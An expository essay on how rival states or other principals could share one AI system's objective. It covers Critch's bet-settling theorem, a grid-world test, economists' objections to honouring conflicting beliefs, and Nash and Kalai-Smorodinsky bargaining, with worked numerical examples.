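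Multiplying by probabilities makes absolute certainty dangerous. If Alice gave an observation zero probability and it occurs, her weight falls to zero and no later evidence can restore it. If Bob also gave it zero probability, every action scores zero, so any action satisfies the theorem. The parties could prevent this by agreeing to give every possible observation at least a small probability in each of their models.

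### Betting with influence

Later writing on forums has mainly reinterpreted the theorem. *Complete Class*, an essay on the foundations of decision theory, half-jokingly calls it "Critch's Futarchy theorem". Futarchy is a proposal for using betting markets to help choose public policies. In Critch's framework, the parties bet their share of the vote instead of money.

*Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* shows that the size of these bets follows the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of their money gamblers should stake, given the odds and their own estimate of the chance of winning. Following it has the same effect as splitting all of one's money between the outcomes in proportion to one's own probabilities. If Alice and Bob start with half the influence each, Alice puts 0.45 on red and 0.05 on green, and Bob does the reverse. If the cake turns out to be red, those who bet on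 red share the whole pool in proportion to their stakes. Alice put up 0.45 of the 0.5 on red, so she gets 0.9 of the influence, as the theorem requires.

A selfish gambler would not bet influence in this way. Once Alice's weight is above two thirds, she gets the whole cake, so going from 0.7 to 0.9 gains her nothing, while going from 0.6 to 0.7 gains her half a cake. The post argues that she would bet with these thresholds in mind if she cared only about herself. But the principals accept or reject a whole policy rather than placing the bets one at a time, and a selfish principal has reason to accept if the policy as a whole is better than its disagreement point. The post therefore goes too far in calling the bets altruistic on the grounds that they keep the policy Pareto-optimal for the whole group.

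Economists had found a similar shift of weight before 2017. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied economies whose consumers hold different beliefs. In any Pareto-optimal allocation, a consumer's long-run survival depends only on beliefs and on discount factors, which measure patience. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, a teaching text, describes a simple case in which a planner divides a fixed supply of goods between two people in each period. The planner's weight on each person equals the probability that a Bayesian observer would assign to that person's model. The division stays constant if the two people hold the same beliefs, but if one person's beliefs are closer to the truth, that person's share approaches the whole supply.

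The party that ends up with most of the goods may still be wrong about the facts. In one QuantEcon simulation, a fair coin decided in each period which of two people's models generated the outcome. Neither person believed this, but one model was closer to the truth. The two people started with equal shares, and after 100 periods the person with the closer model held 92% of the goods on average. When two different models are equally far from the truth, each person's share keeps swinging between nearly everything and nearly nothing.

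The same process could quickly undo an equal split of weight in an AI system's objective. Suppose two states start with equal weights, and every day the first state's model gives the system's observation a probability of 0.6 while the second's gives it 0.5. The ratio of their weights then grows by a factor of 1.2 a day. After 30 days it is about 237 to 1, and the second state's weight is below half a per cent. The states would therefore have to bargain over what the system will observe and how long it will run, as well as the initial weights.

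Filan asked Critch why nobody had proved such a basic and mathematically simple theorem earlier. Critch guessed that researchers who study sequences of decisions and those who study differences in belief had not combined their subjects. Some economists had, but Blume and Easley studied how consumption is divided, whereas Critch's theorem applies to any actions a system might take and any utility function over the course of events.

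### A test in a grid world

Desai and colleagues built a small system of this kind in 2018 and tested it in a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard game for testing AI programs. The system moves north, south, east or west on a grid and receives a reward when it reaches a goal. Principal 1 values reaching squares marked 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 values reaching squares marked 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that a move fails with probability 0.2 and puts the system on the wrong neighbouring square. The researchers calculated the system's policy beforehand with point-based value iteration, which finds good actions for a sample of possible beliefs, in this case 331.

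In the first run, every move actually succeeded. The system set off towards goal 2 in the top right corner. At frame 9, after eight successful moves, it turned downwards and headed for goal 1.

Each success has probability 1 in Principal 1's model and 0.8 in Principal 2's. The paper does not give the starting weights, but the calculation is simple if they are equal.

| Successful moves in a row | Probability in Principal 2's model | Principal 1's weight | Principal 2's weight |
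|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The last row comes from 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17 and 1 / (1 + 0.17) ≈ 0.86. If Principal 2 had started with a weight of 0.8, eight successes would have raised Principal 1's weight only to about 0.6. When the system changes direction depends on the starting weights, the locations of the goals, and the evidence.

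The researchers then put the same policy into a slippery world, where the first move failed. Principal 1 had given failure no chance, so its weight immediately fell to zero and the system went to goal 2. If Principal 1 had allowed a 1% chance of failure and started with equal weight, one failed move would have reduced its weight to about 0.05, and 15 successful moves in a row would then have put it ahead.

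A party that expects to lose may be tempted to end the cooperation, so Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal would see its prospects. At each point in a run, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times in the world that the losing principal believed in, and averaged the reward. Principal 2's forecast stayed high until frame 9, then dropped sharply when the system turned towards goal 1. In the slippery world, Principal 1's forecast collapsed as soon as its weight reached zero.

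Principal 2's forecast stayed high for so long partly because Principal 2 expected a move to fail. Under its own model, eight successes in a row had only a 17% chance, and a single failure would have given it all the weight. If the principals had started with equal weights, Principal 2's weight would have fallen to about 0.17 after seven successes, while its forecast was still high. A principal can therefore lose most of its weight before it sees any reason to worry.

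### What the theorem assumes

The experiment shows that the method works in a very small case. The three published reviews of the paper by Desai and colleagues praised the idea, but Reviewers 1 and 3 wanted more varied tests. The system could always see which square it was on, so the experiment did not test the partial observation that the theory allows. Reviewer 3 also objected to the name "negotiable reinforcement learning". The system calculates its actions from models that the principals supply in advance, rather than learning from rewards by trial and error.

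Reviewer 2 called the paper "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, because they often prefer a fair arrangement to one that is Pareto-optimal but unfair to them. The reviewer also thought it impractical to assume that the system knows the principals' beliefs, since they may be unwilling or unable to state them precisely. If a government can say only that an attack is "unlikely", the system has no number by which to multiply that government's weight. Reviewer 3 pointed to existing planning methods that work with imprecise probabilities and might suit such principals better.

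The theorem also requires common knowledge of the policy and of the principals' priors. Each principal must know what the other believes, know that the other knows this, and so on. Each must have finished revising its beliefs in response. The economist Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same prior cannot have common knowledge that they disagree. So if the principals reason as Bayesians, a disagreement that meets Critch's condition must come from different priors. In the interview with Filan, Critch defended the assumption of different priors as realistic, because people differ in their genes, culture and education.

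Critch was much more doubtful about common knowledge of a disagreement. Two people arguing about whether people need privacy from AI systems may eventually reduce the dispute to a prediction about whether those without privacy will be distressed, but they may still mean different things by "distressed". Critch made this point against Aumann's theorem, but it also applies to his own theorem. Two states might write a bet about "hostile acts" into a shared system and later discover that they had been predicting different things.

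Secrets cause another problem. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she has not, she should treat his beliefs as information and revise her own. Critch suggests that she might give up some weight in return for his evidence. He also sketches a procedure in which each party states what it would believe for every belief the other might hold, and the parties then look for a pair of beliefs that satisfies both. There may be several such pairs, and he leaves open how to choose between them. Rival states are especially far from meeting the theorem's condition because their intelligence services guard their evidence.

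The principals in the model change their beliefs only when they observe something new. Real people and computers also revise their beliefs by reasoning for longer, and Critch told Filan that ignoring this was a major shortcoming of the framework. The model also sharply separates the system from its environment. Critch calls this highly inappropriate for a machine that others could copy or simulate, since someone might exploit its predictable policy to extort concessions from it.

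Finally, the formula assumes that the principals do nothing to affect the result after launch. This matters a great deal when observations determine who gains weight. In the cake example, Alice could paint the cake red before the robot sees it. A state with half the weight in a shared security system could likewise stage or hide the incidents on which its weight depends, and it would gain weight as if it had predicted them well.

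## Whether a compromise should honour conflicting beliefs

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet on the cake to an even split, but only because they disagree about its colour and each is confident of being right. At least one of them has misjudged the odds. Some economists object that such an agreement is not a good reason for a machine or anyone else acting for them to carry out the bet.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

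In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls unanimity spurious when people agree on what to do but not on the reasons for doing it. In his example, a poor, traditional country can have a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour at no cost. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to bring in many foreign goods and customs and end the old way of life, which they dislike. The rest want it because they expect only a little extra traffic, which would make life easier without changing the old ways. Mongin argues that the organisation paying for the bridge should give this unanimous wish no weight, because it needs reasons for its decision and the people's reasons conflict. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives an example closer to rival states, in which both sides agree to go to war because each is confident.

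The cake bet has the same structure. Alice needs the probability of red to be more than 2/3 and Bob needs it to be less than 1/3, so no single probability could justify the bet to both.

Mongin also applies his objection when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the first effect and tolerates the second, and the other group does the reverse. Mongin still thinks their agreement should not count. That view would rule out most bargains between rivals, who need to accept the same policy but not for the same reasons. For example, one state may accept a shared research system for the vaccine and the other for the batteries.

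In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) object only to conflicts of belief. If one person prefers apples and another prefers bananas, trading fruit benefits both, because tastes cannot be wrong. Now suppose two people bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One puts the chance at 2/3 and the other at 1/3. The algebra is the same as for the fruit trade, but the two probabilities cannot both be right.

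### One belief and one utility function

One remedy is for the machine to use the average of the parties' probabilities and, separately, the average of their utilities. If the parties give a red cake probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a robot that weights them equally would use 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. But the economists Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, found that no such machine can respect every unanimous preference.

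The cake shows why. Compare the bet with its reverse, which gives a red cake to Bob and a green one to Alice. Each of them expects 27 from the bet and 3 from the reverse, so they agree that the bet is better. Suppose the robot gives red a probability of *q*, values Alice getting the cake at u_A and values Bob getting it at u_B. For the robot, the bet is better than its reverse by

(2*q* − 1) × (u_A − u_B).

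This is positive only if both brackets are positive or both are negative. The robot must therefore side with one person on both the facts and the values, either thinking red more likely and favouring Alice, or thinking green more likely and favouring Bob. If it gives their beliefs and their values equal weight, both brackets are zero, and it is indifferent to a choice that matters a great deal to both of them.

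Mongin's theorem generalises this. If a group that maximises expected utility must share every strict preference that its members share, it has to adopt one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. If it must also respect unanimous indifference, no rule works. The theorem doesn't apply to Critch's machine, because the machine's imaginary coin ties each party's beliefs to that party's goals. The value of an outcome then depends on how the coin landed, and the theorem excludes utilities that depend on the state of the world.

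Averaging becomes possible under a weaker unanimity condition. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when its members hold identical beliefs about the options. The group's probabilities and utilities are then both weighted sums of the members' own. Alice and Bob's preference for the bet no longer binds the robot, because they disagree about the chance of red. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* describes this approach as suited to decisions that a country must make for everyone at once, such as whether to use nuclear power or go to war. A jointly owned AI system would make many decisions of this kind.

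According to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), even the weaker condition can bind the group to a preference that every member would abandon if they pooled their private information. An example of Mongin's shows how shared probabilities can mislead. One ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, then state the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 10%, the average is 10%. But only a person who drew white would give that answer, so both balls were white and the number is certainly even.

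### Deals that a shared belief could justify

Another approach leaves the parties' beliefs as they are and rules out certain deals. Under the no-betting criterion in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, a deal counts as an improvement if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and if there is at least one set of probabilities that they could all hold and still prefer the deal.

The criterion allows people with different beliefs to share risks. In one example, a computer scientist has an idea for a company that would earn $10 million if it succeeded and lose the initial $1 million if it failed. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but will not risk her own money. An investor who puts it at 0.3 offers the $1 million in return for half the profit. By his own estimate, he gains 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million on average. The deal passes the second test, which the cake bet fails, because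 both would want it at any shared probability of success above one in six.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that the second test can be applied without knowing the parties' beliefs. For every way of weighting the parties' utilities, the deal must raise the weighted sum in at least one state of the world. With equal weights, the cake bet scores 15 whether the cake is red or green, while the even split scores 20, so the bet fails. Two governments could run this check on a proposed policy without disclosing their forecasts, although they would have to disclose their utilities.

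The answer can depend on which possibilities the parties list. Suppose Abigail and Bart can each keep 2 units of income or put them into a joint project. There are three possible results:

| Result of the project | Abigail receives | Bart receives |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 4 |

Abigail is certain of the first result and Bart is certain of the second. The project passes the no-betting criterion because each of them would expect about 2.3 if all three results were equally likely. Yet both consider the third result impossible, and without it the project is a pure bet. A negotiator could therefore make a bet pass the criterion by adding a far-fetched event that benefits everyone. Gilboa and colleagues accept that the possible states must be defined carefully. They keep the criterion broad because, if some of the parties are wrong, all of them may be wrong.

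Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a rule that avoids this problem. A deal passes only if every party prefers it under each party's beliefs. Abigail's project fails this test because, under her beliefs, Bart gets nothing. The investment in the company passes because both sides gain whether the chance of success is 0.3 or 0.9.

One can defend people's right to act on their own beliefs, as they do on their own tastes. Gilboa and colleagues do not share this view, and think the case for restricting bets is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. A government that stakes its citizens' share of a powerful AI system on its own forecast is in a similar position.

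### The locked safe

Rivals have to sign an agreement before it can bind them, and they judge it by the beliefs they hold at the time. Dai gave an example in 2008. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind because their priors differ. They can try the lock the next day and must decide before then whether to merge.

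If they stay separate, each will try its own combination and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they merge into an AI that averages their priors, it will give each combination a probability of 0.45. Trying one is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so the merged AI will leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

If each AI counts only what it would win with its own guess, these are the numbers from the cake example divided by ten. Trying both combinations fails the no-betting criterion compared with keeping both dollars, because at any shared belief the two guesses are together worth at most 3 and the dollars are worth 4. An outside observer might well approve of the merged AI's caution, but building it in prevents the merger and saves neither dollar, because the two AIs will act on their beliefs anyway if they stay separate.

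A merged AI that judged each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs would try both combinations and give the contents to whichever AI had guessed correctly. Each would again expect 2.7, so neither would expect to lose by merging in this case, and both could accept the merger for its other advantages. Critch and Russell defend bet-settling on similar grounds, but add that the parties must remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled.

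A rule against bets does less damage if it compares an agreement with what would happen without one. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each. Each is 80% sure of winning a war, which would cost each side 0.1. Both expect 0.7 from fighting, so both reject an even split worth 0.5. Suppose they also trust a simulation to show who would win, and could have a shared AI system award the territory to whichever state wins the simulation. Each would expect 0.8 from this arrangement.

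No shared belief about the chances of victory would lead both states to prefer the simulation to the even split, so choosing it over the split is a bet. The simulation does pass the no-betting criterion when compared with war, because each side saves 0.1 whatever the chances of victory. A rule that used the even split as its standard would forbid the simulation, and the states might then go to war because neither would sign the even split.

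Some bets still fail the criterion. If Alice and Bob could each be sure of 22 without an agreement, the bet would fail, because its total of 30 at any shared belief is less than their combined 44. The rule would then leave them with no agreement, since neither would accept the even split. Whether that matters depends on what else the agreement would have prevented, such as a race to build AI systems.

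### Sharing evidence before signing

Some disagreements would disappear if the parties compared what they knew. By Aumann's 1976 theorem, two people with the same prior must agree once their conclusions are common knowledge, even if they never share their evidence. In the urn example, if both people announce 10%, each can infer that the other drew a white ball, and both revise to 100%. If one announces 10% and the other 90%, they can infer that exactly one ball was white, and both revise to 0%.

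Rivals may not meet these conditions. Dai's two AIs have different priors, so they could share all their evidence and still disagree about the combination. States can also lie about their beliefs, in which case the other side learns little from an announcement. Gilboa and colleagues cite the large volume of trading on financial markets as a sign that beliefs still differ in practice, despite Aumann's result. Trading volume is indirect evidence, since people also trade to share risks or raise cash.

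How far a compromise should honour conflicting beliefs depends on why the parties disagree. If two states have seen the same evidence and still disagree, each enters a bet knowing what the other knows. But if one has secret intelligence, the bet shifts weight in the compromise towards that state, and the other would have refused the bet had it known.

Giving up weight in return for such evidence, which Critch calls information trade, can benefit both sides. Suppose a shared system divides its time between state A's vaccine and state B's batteries. Only one of two vaccine candidates works, and A thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. A's expected utility is 20 times the share of time spent on the vaccine, times the chance that the system works on the right candidate. If the vaccine gets half the time, A expects 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5. B has trial data that would identify the right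 candidate. If A accepts a lower weight in return for the data, and the vaccine then gets 40% of the time, A expects 20 × 0.4 × 1 = 8. B gains too, because the batteries now get 60% of the time.

A must agree on what it will give in exchange for the data before it sees them, and once it has seen them it has no reason to give anything. The states could address this by writing the change in weights into the agreement and giving the data directly to the system. Critch leaves the design of an efficient procedure to later work.

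Bet-settling also gives a party a reason to keep its evidence secret. Suppose Bob is 90% sure of green because he has seen the baker's order, and Alice would agree with him if she saw it too. If he says nothing, he expects 27 from the bet. If he shows her the order, she will no longer bet, and they will split the cake for 20 each. Alice would have to offer him something worth at least 7 to make him reveal it. Under a rule that forbids bets, he gets 20 either way, so he has no such reason to hide the order. Requiring the parties to exchange evidence before they bet would not solve the problem, because Bob could stay silent during the exchange and bet afterwards.

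## How the weights are set by bargaining

The parties must choose the initial weights for a system that settles bets, and Pareto-optimality gives them little guidance. Suppose states A and B must divide the computing power of a shared AI system. A's utility is its share, *x*, and B's is the square root of its own share, √(1 − *x*). Without an agreement, both get 0. Every value of *x* from 0 to 1 is Pareto-optimal, even 1, which leaves B with nothing. Critch acknowledges that his theorem reduces the bargaining problem to a choice among parts of the frontier, but leaves that choice open.

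The square root makes B averse to risk. To B, a guaranteed quarter of the computing (√0.25 = 0.5) is as good as a coin toss for all of it (0.5 × 1 = 0.5). B might, for example, need a modest amount to protect its power grid and have much less use for any beyond that. A is neutral about risk, so it would need a guaranteed half to give up the coin toss.

### The largest product of gains

The mathematician John Nash studied how much two parties should each expect from a chance to cooperate. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. His solution rests on four conditions, or axioms:

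- Pareto-optimality: the parties do not settle for an agreement if another would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: the agreement stays the same if one party multiplies its utilities by a positive number or adds a constant to them.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose an agreement from a long list, they also choose it from any shorter list that still contains it.

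Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. The parties choose the agreement with the largest value of

(U_A − d_A) × (U_B − d_B),

where d_A and d_B are their utilities at the disagreement point. Each bracket is one party's gain from the agreement.

In the earlier vaccine and battery example, each state expected 4 from building alone. The flexible split gives each of them 7, so the product of their gains is 3 × 3 = 9. Under the lottery with a one-third chance of vaccine only, they get 8 and 5, so the product is 4 × 1 = 4. Nash's rule therefore selects the flexible split.

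For the computing power, the product is *x*√(1 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 2/3. A gets two thirds of the computing power and a utility of 0.667, while B gets one third and a utility of 0.577. A transfer raises the product as long as it raises one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Starting from an even split, moving one percentage point of the computing power to A raises A's gain by 2% and lowers B's by about 1%. At two thirds, the same transfer changes both gains by about 1.5%, so the product stops rising.

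Three years later, Nash reached the same answer from a model of the negotiation itself. Each party names the utility it demands. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they demanded. Otherwise, both get their disagreement utilities. Many pairs of demands are stable, because neither party gains by changing a demand that just fits with the other's. Nash then made it slightly uncertain which demands are compatible, so that a higher demand brings a higher risk of breakdown. Abreu and Pearce (2007) recount in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* that only the product-maximising pair remains as this uncertainty shrinks to zero.

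### From the product to the weights

A machine that maximises a weighted sum can carry out Nash's solution. The weights come from a step in his 1950 proof:

1. Rescale each party's utility so that its gain at the product-maximising agreement is 1. The product there is now 1 × 1 = 1.
2. Suppose some other feasible agreement had rescaled gains that added up to more than 2. A lottery that gave this agreement a small chance, and otherwise kept the first one, would have a product above 1.
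3. That is impossible, since 1 is the largest product. So no agreement has rescaled gains that add up to more than 2, and the Nash solution maximises their sum.
4. Rescaling divided each party's utility by its gain. In the original units, the weight of each party is therefore one over its gain.

(To finish the proof, Nash drew a square that contains all the feasible points and touches the line where the gains add up to 2. Symmetry and Pareto-optimality select the point (1, 1) from the square, and independence of irrelevant alternatives makes it the choice from the smaller set as well.)

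For the computing power, the weights are 1/0.667 = 1.5 for A and 1/0.577 ≈ 1.73 for B. A machine that maximises 1.5*x* + 1.73√(1 − *x*) chooses *x* = 2/3. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.46 and 0.54, so B has the larger weight even though it gets only a third of the computing power. A negotiator who told B's parliament only that B had won 54% of the weight would badly mislead it about B's share.

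The states cannot use this formula to find their agreement, because they need to know the gains before they can calculate the weights. They have to bargain over outcomes first, as Treutlein recommends, and then give the machine weights that produce the outcome they chose. The machine does not need the disagreement point as an input. The weights still reflect how the disagreement point affected the bargain, even if the states' alternatives later change.

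If the parties need a lottery, the bargain also sets its odds. If Dai's paperclip and staple AIs would both get nothing without a merger, Nash's rule selects a fair coin toss. If war would give the paperclip AI 0.5 and the staple AI 0.2, the chance of paperclips rises to about 66%.

The method also works for parties who disagree about facts, as long as each calculates its gain from its own beliefs. If Alice and Bob would get nothing without an agreement, the bet on the cake gives each a gain of 27, and their initial weights are equal. If Alice could get 20 for certain on her own, her gain would fall to 7 and her initial weight would rise to 0.79. The robot would carry out the same bet, because 0.79 is within the range of weights that support it. The policy starts to change in her favour only when her alternative is worth more than 21.

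Scott Garrabrant, who was a researcher at MIRI, defended maximising products in a 2022 series of essays on "geometric rationality". One of his arguments is that the product reconciles the utilitarian ideal of the largest total with the egalitarian ideal of equal gains. If each party's weight is one over its gain at the Nash solution, that solution has the largest weighted total, and each party's weighted gain is 1. No other ratio of weights achieves both. The property is attractive, but the weights themselves create the equality. In the computing example, A still gets twice as much computing as B.

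Garrabrant accepts that a group that maximises products violates the Independence axiom that Harsanyi relied on. Rivals should therefore apply this rule only once, when they choose the policy, as with other rules that favour lotteries.

### An alternative to Nash's rule

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the easiest of Nash's axioms to dispute. Suppose Nash's solution gives A two thirds of the computing, and a treaty then bars A from having more than that. The solution doesn't change, so A gets everything the treaty allows it, even though the treaty has reduced the most A could hope for without reducing the most B could. Nash defended the axiom by arguing that if the parties considered two thirds fair when every option was available, they should be willing to rule out options they were not going to choose.

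In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that a different set of axioms leads to a different unique solution. According to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they replaced the disputed axiom with a monotonicity requirement. Roughly, if A's best possible result stays the same and B can do at least as well as before at every level of A's utility, B should not end up worse off.

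Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose A and B can give a machine to A, for utilities of (1, 0), give it to B, for (0, 1), or run a joint project worth 0.75 to each. They can also hold lotteries over these options. Nash's rule selects the joint project. Engineers then redesign the project so that it is worth 1 to A and 0.7 to B. For any positive level of A's utility, a lottery between the new project and giving B the machine can now give B more than was possible before. But Nash's rule selects the new project with certainty, and B's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7. A state that foresaw this loss might obstruct a technical improvement.

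Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule compares each party's gain with the largest gain it could have hoped for. It selects the point on the frontier where the two parties receive the same fraction of their best possible gains. With the redesigned project, a lottery gives both parties 0.77, so both benefit from the engineers' work. For the computing power, each state's best possible utility is 1, so the rule requires

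*x* = √(1 − *x*),

which gives *x* ≈ 0.618. The treaty that bars A from having more than two thirds would reduce this to about 0.48, because A's best possible gain would be smaller. A party can therefore gain from arguments about options that nobody expects to choose. Rivals who adopt this rule should expect to spend part of their negotiation on which extreme policies belong on the list.

The egalitarian solution, which the economist Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. On the present scales, it also gives A 61.8% of the computing. But it is not scale-invariant. If B multiplied all its utilities by ten, the rule would give A 99% of the computing, because B's remaining 1% would then count as a gain of about 1. Rivals can use the rule only if they have agreed on how to compare their utilities, which is also a difficulty with weighted sums.

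| Rule | A's share | B's share | A's utility | B's utility | Weights that lead to this choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.46 and 0.54 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Egalitarian, on these scales | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.45 and 0.55 |

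### Why risk aversion costs B

If B were also neutral about risk, every rule with equal treatment would allow an even split, and both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's would require it. Nash's paper gives the corresponding result for money, that both parties make the same profit if they value money in proportion to its amount. Because B is averse to risk, it loses a sixth of all the computing under Nash's rule and about 12% of it under Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

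B gets the smaller share because it has more to fear from a breakdown. Suppose the states are about to agree on an even split when A asks for 51%. A would risk almost a 2% chance of breakdown to get the extra point. B would risk only about a 1% chance to avoid giving it up, since B values its first units of computing much more than its last. A can therefore hold out for longer. As A's share grows, A has more to lose, and when it reaches two thirds, the two are equally willing to risk a breakdown. The economist Rasmusen's bargaining model uses a similar idea, that the party with the larger share has less reason to be tough, but in his model the parties split evenly.

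This result is troubling if B is cautious because it is poor or vulnerable. Because Nash's rule is scale-invariant, it cannot account for how urgently B needs the computing, which would require comparing B's utility with A's. The rule predicts what equally skilled bargainers would accept, but that outcome may not be fair.

One recent proposal makes risk aversion irrelevant. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, consider two parties who, like the owners of a shared system, must choose one policy. They measure a policy's value to a party by the fraction of all possible policies that the party considers no better. The compromise is the policy that maximizes the lower of the two fractions. If A and B measure policies by A's share of the computing, the fractions are *x* and 1 − *x*, and the compromise is an even split. B's square root has no effect because it does not change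 B's ranking of the policies.

Echenique and Núñez also describe a procedure that a mediator could run without knowing either party's preferences. A proposes a set of policies. B either chooses one of them or proposes another set at least as large, from which A must choose. If A offers only policies that give A a share of 60% to 100%, B will reject them and offer 0 to 40%, so A will end up with 40%. A does best by offering 50% to 100%, and B chooses 50%.

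The parties must still agree on how to measure the size of a set of policies, and different measures can give different compromises. The procedure also has no step at which a party can walk away. If A could secure 60% of the computing by itself, it would have no reason to take part.

### How a lead becomes weight

So far, both states have had nothing to fall back on. In practice, one developer may have better chips, more engineers or a system that is already close to completion. Suppose a state with a lead could build its own system with a quarter of the computing power of the shared one. This would give A a disagreement utility of 0.25, or B one of √0.25 = 0.5. Nash's rule then gives these results:

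| What each state could secure alone | A's share under the agreement | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither could secure anything | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| A could secure a quarter, B nothing | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A could secure half, B nothing | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| B could secure a quarter, A nothing | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Each could secure a quarter | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

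A better alternative raises a party's weight because Nash's formula divides by the party's gain from agreement, which a better alternative reduces. An alternative worth a quarter of the computing raises A's share by 8 percentage points but B's by 26. B lost so much in the original bargain because it feared ending up with nothing, and having its own system removes that fear. A cautious state therefore has an especially strong reason to keep an independent AI programme running while it negotiates a shared one, and also a reason to exaggerate its own programme's progress.

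Power still matters when the parties divide the objective, because the control they have outside the shared system determines their weights inside it. If A could secure 95% of the computing on its own, Nash's rule would leave B with less than 2%. B would accept this because it would otherwise get nothing.

With three or more parties, groups can leave as well as individuals. Suppose a system shared by three states would be worth 12, any two of them could build one worth 9, and a state on its own would get nothing. If utility can be transferred like money, the product rule, which maximises the product of individual gains, gives each state 4. But two of the states could leave and get 4.5 each. The value of leaving may depend on what the third state does next, such as racing against them. The product rule ignores what groups could get on their own, so weights that make every state better off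 than it would be alone may still give two of them a reason to leave.

### Bargaining before the leader is known

The parties can bargain now, before they know who will lead, or wait until they know. Suppose A and B are equally likely to take the lead, and the leader will be able to secure a quarter of the computing alone. If they wait, A will get 75% of the computing if it leads and 41% if B does. Waiting gives A an expected utility of 0.58 and B an expected utility of 0.63.

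Both states would do better to agree today on any fixed share for A between 58.0% and 59.8% than to wait. B is willing to give up some computing, on average, to avoid the risk of falling behind. The range is narrow because only B benefits from avoiding that risk. If both states were neutral about risk, waiting would give each half the computing on average, which is no worse than agreeing today on an even split.

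Early agreement is much more attractive if racing would destroy part of what the states could have obtained, together or alone. If it would destroy a tenth, any fixed share for A between about 52% and 64% would be better for both states than waiting. Both could accept such a share out of self-interest, as long as each admitted that the other might win.

Optimism can prevent such a deal. If each state is 80% sure that it will lead, A will insist on at least 68% today, while B will let A have no more than 49%. If they had an easy way to find out who would have won the race, they could instead let the division depend on that, as in the earlier bet on a simulated war.

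An early agreement must also hold after the parties learn who is ahead. The leader will then regret signing and may try to reopen the terms. Bargaining early therefore requires a stronger commitment than bargaining late, when the terms already reflect the leader's position.

### Threats and the preparation of harm

In his 1950 paper, Nash assumed that neither party could affect the other without its consent. He dropped this assumption in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Abreu and Pearce summarise the 1953 model as having two stages. In the first, each party chooses a threat, meaning what it will do if the talks fail, and the two threats determine the disagreement point. In the second, the parties receive the Nash solution for that point. Each party chooses its threat for its effect on the agreement and expects never to carry it out.

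Suppose the utilities of A and B work like money, and a shared system would give them a total of 10. Nash's solution gives each party its disagreement utility plus half of what remains, so A receives

(10 + d_A − d_B) / 2.

Only the difference between the two alternatives matters. A threat that would hurt both parties equally changes nothing, but A gains from a threat that would hurt B more than A.

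Say that each state would get 4 on its own, so that they split the 10 evenly. A then develops the ability to disable B's data centres. An attack would cost A 1 and B 3, so the disagreement point moves from (4, 4) to (3, 1). The agreement now gives A 6 and B 4. If B develops the same ability, the disagreement point becomes (0, 0), and they return to an even split. Suppose that developing the weapon costs 0.5, whether or not the state ever uses it:

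| | B does not prepare | B prepares |
|---|---|---|
| A does not prepare | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 4, B gets 5.5 |
| A prepares | A gets 5.5, B gets 4 | A gets 4.5, B gets 4.5 |

Each state gains 0.5 by preparing, whatever the other does. But if both prepare, each ends up with 4.5 instead of 5. If the talks then fail, each gets nothing, rather than the 4 it would have received if neither had prepared.

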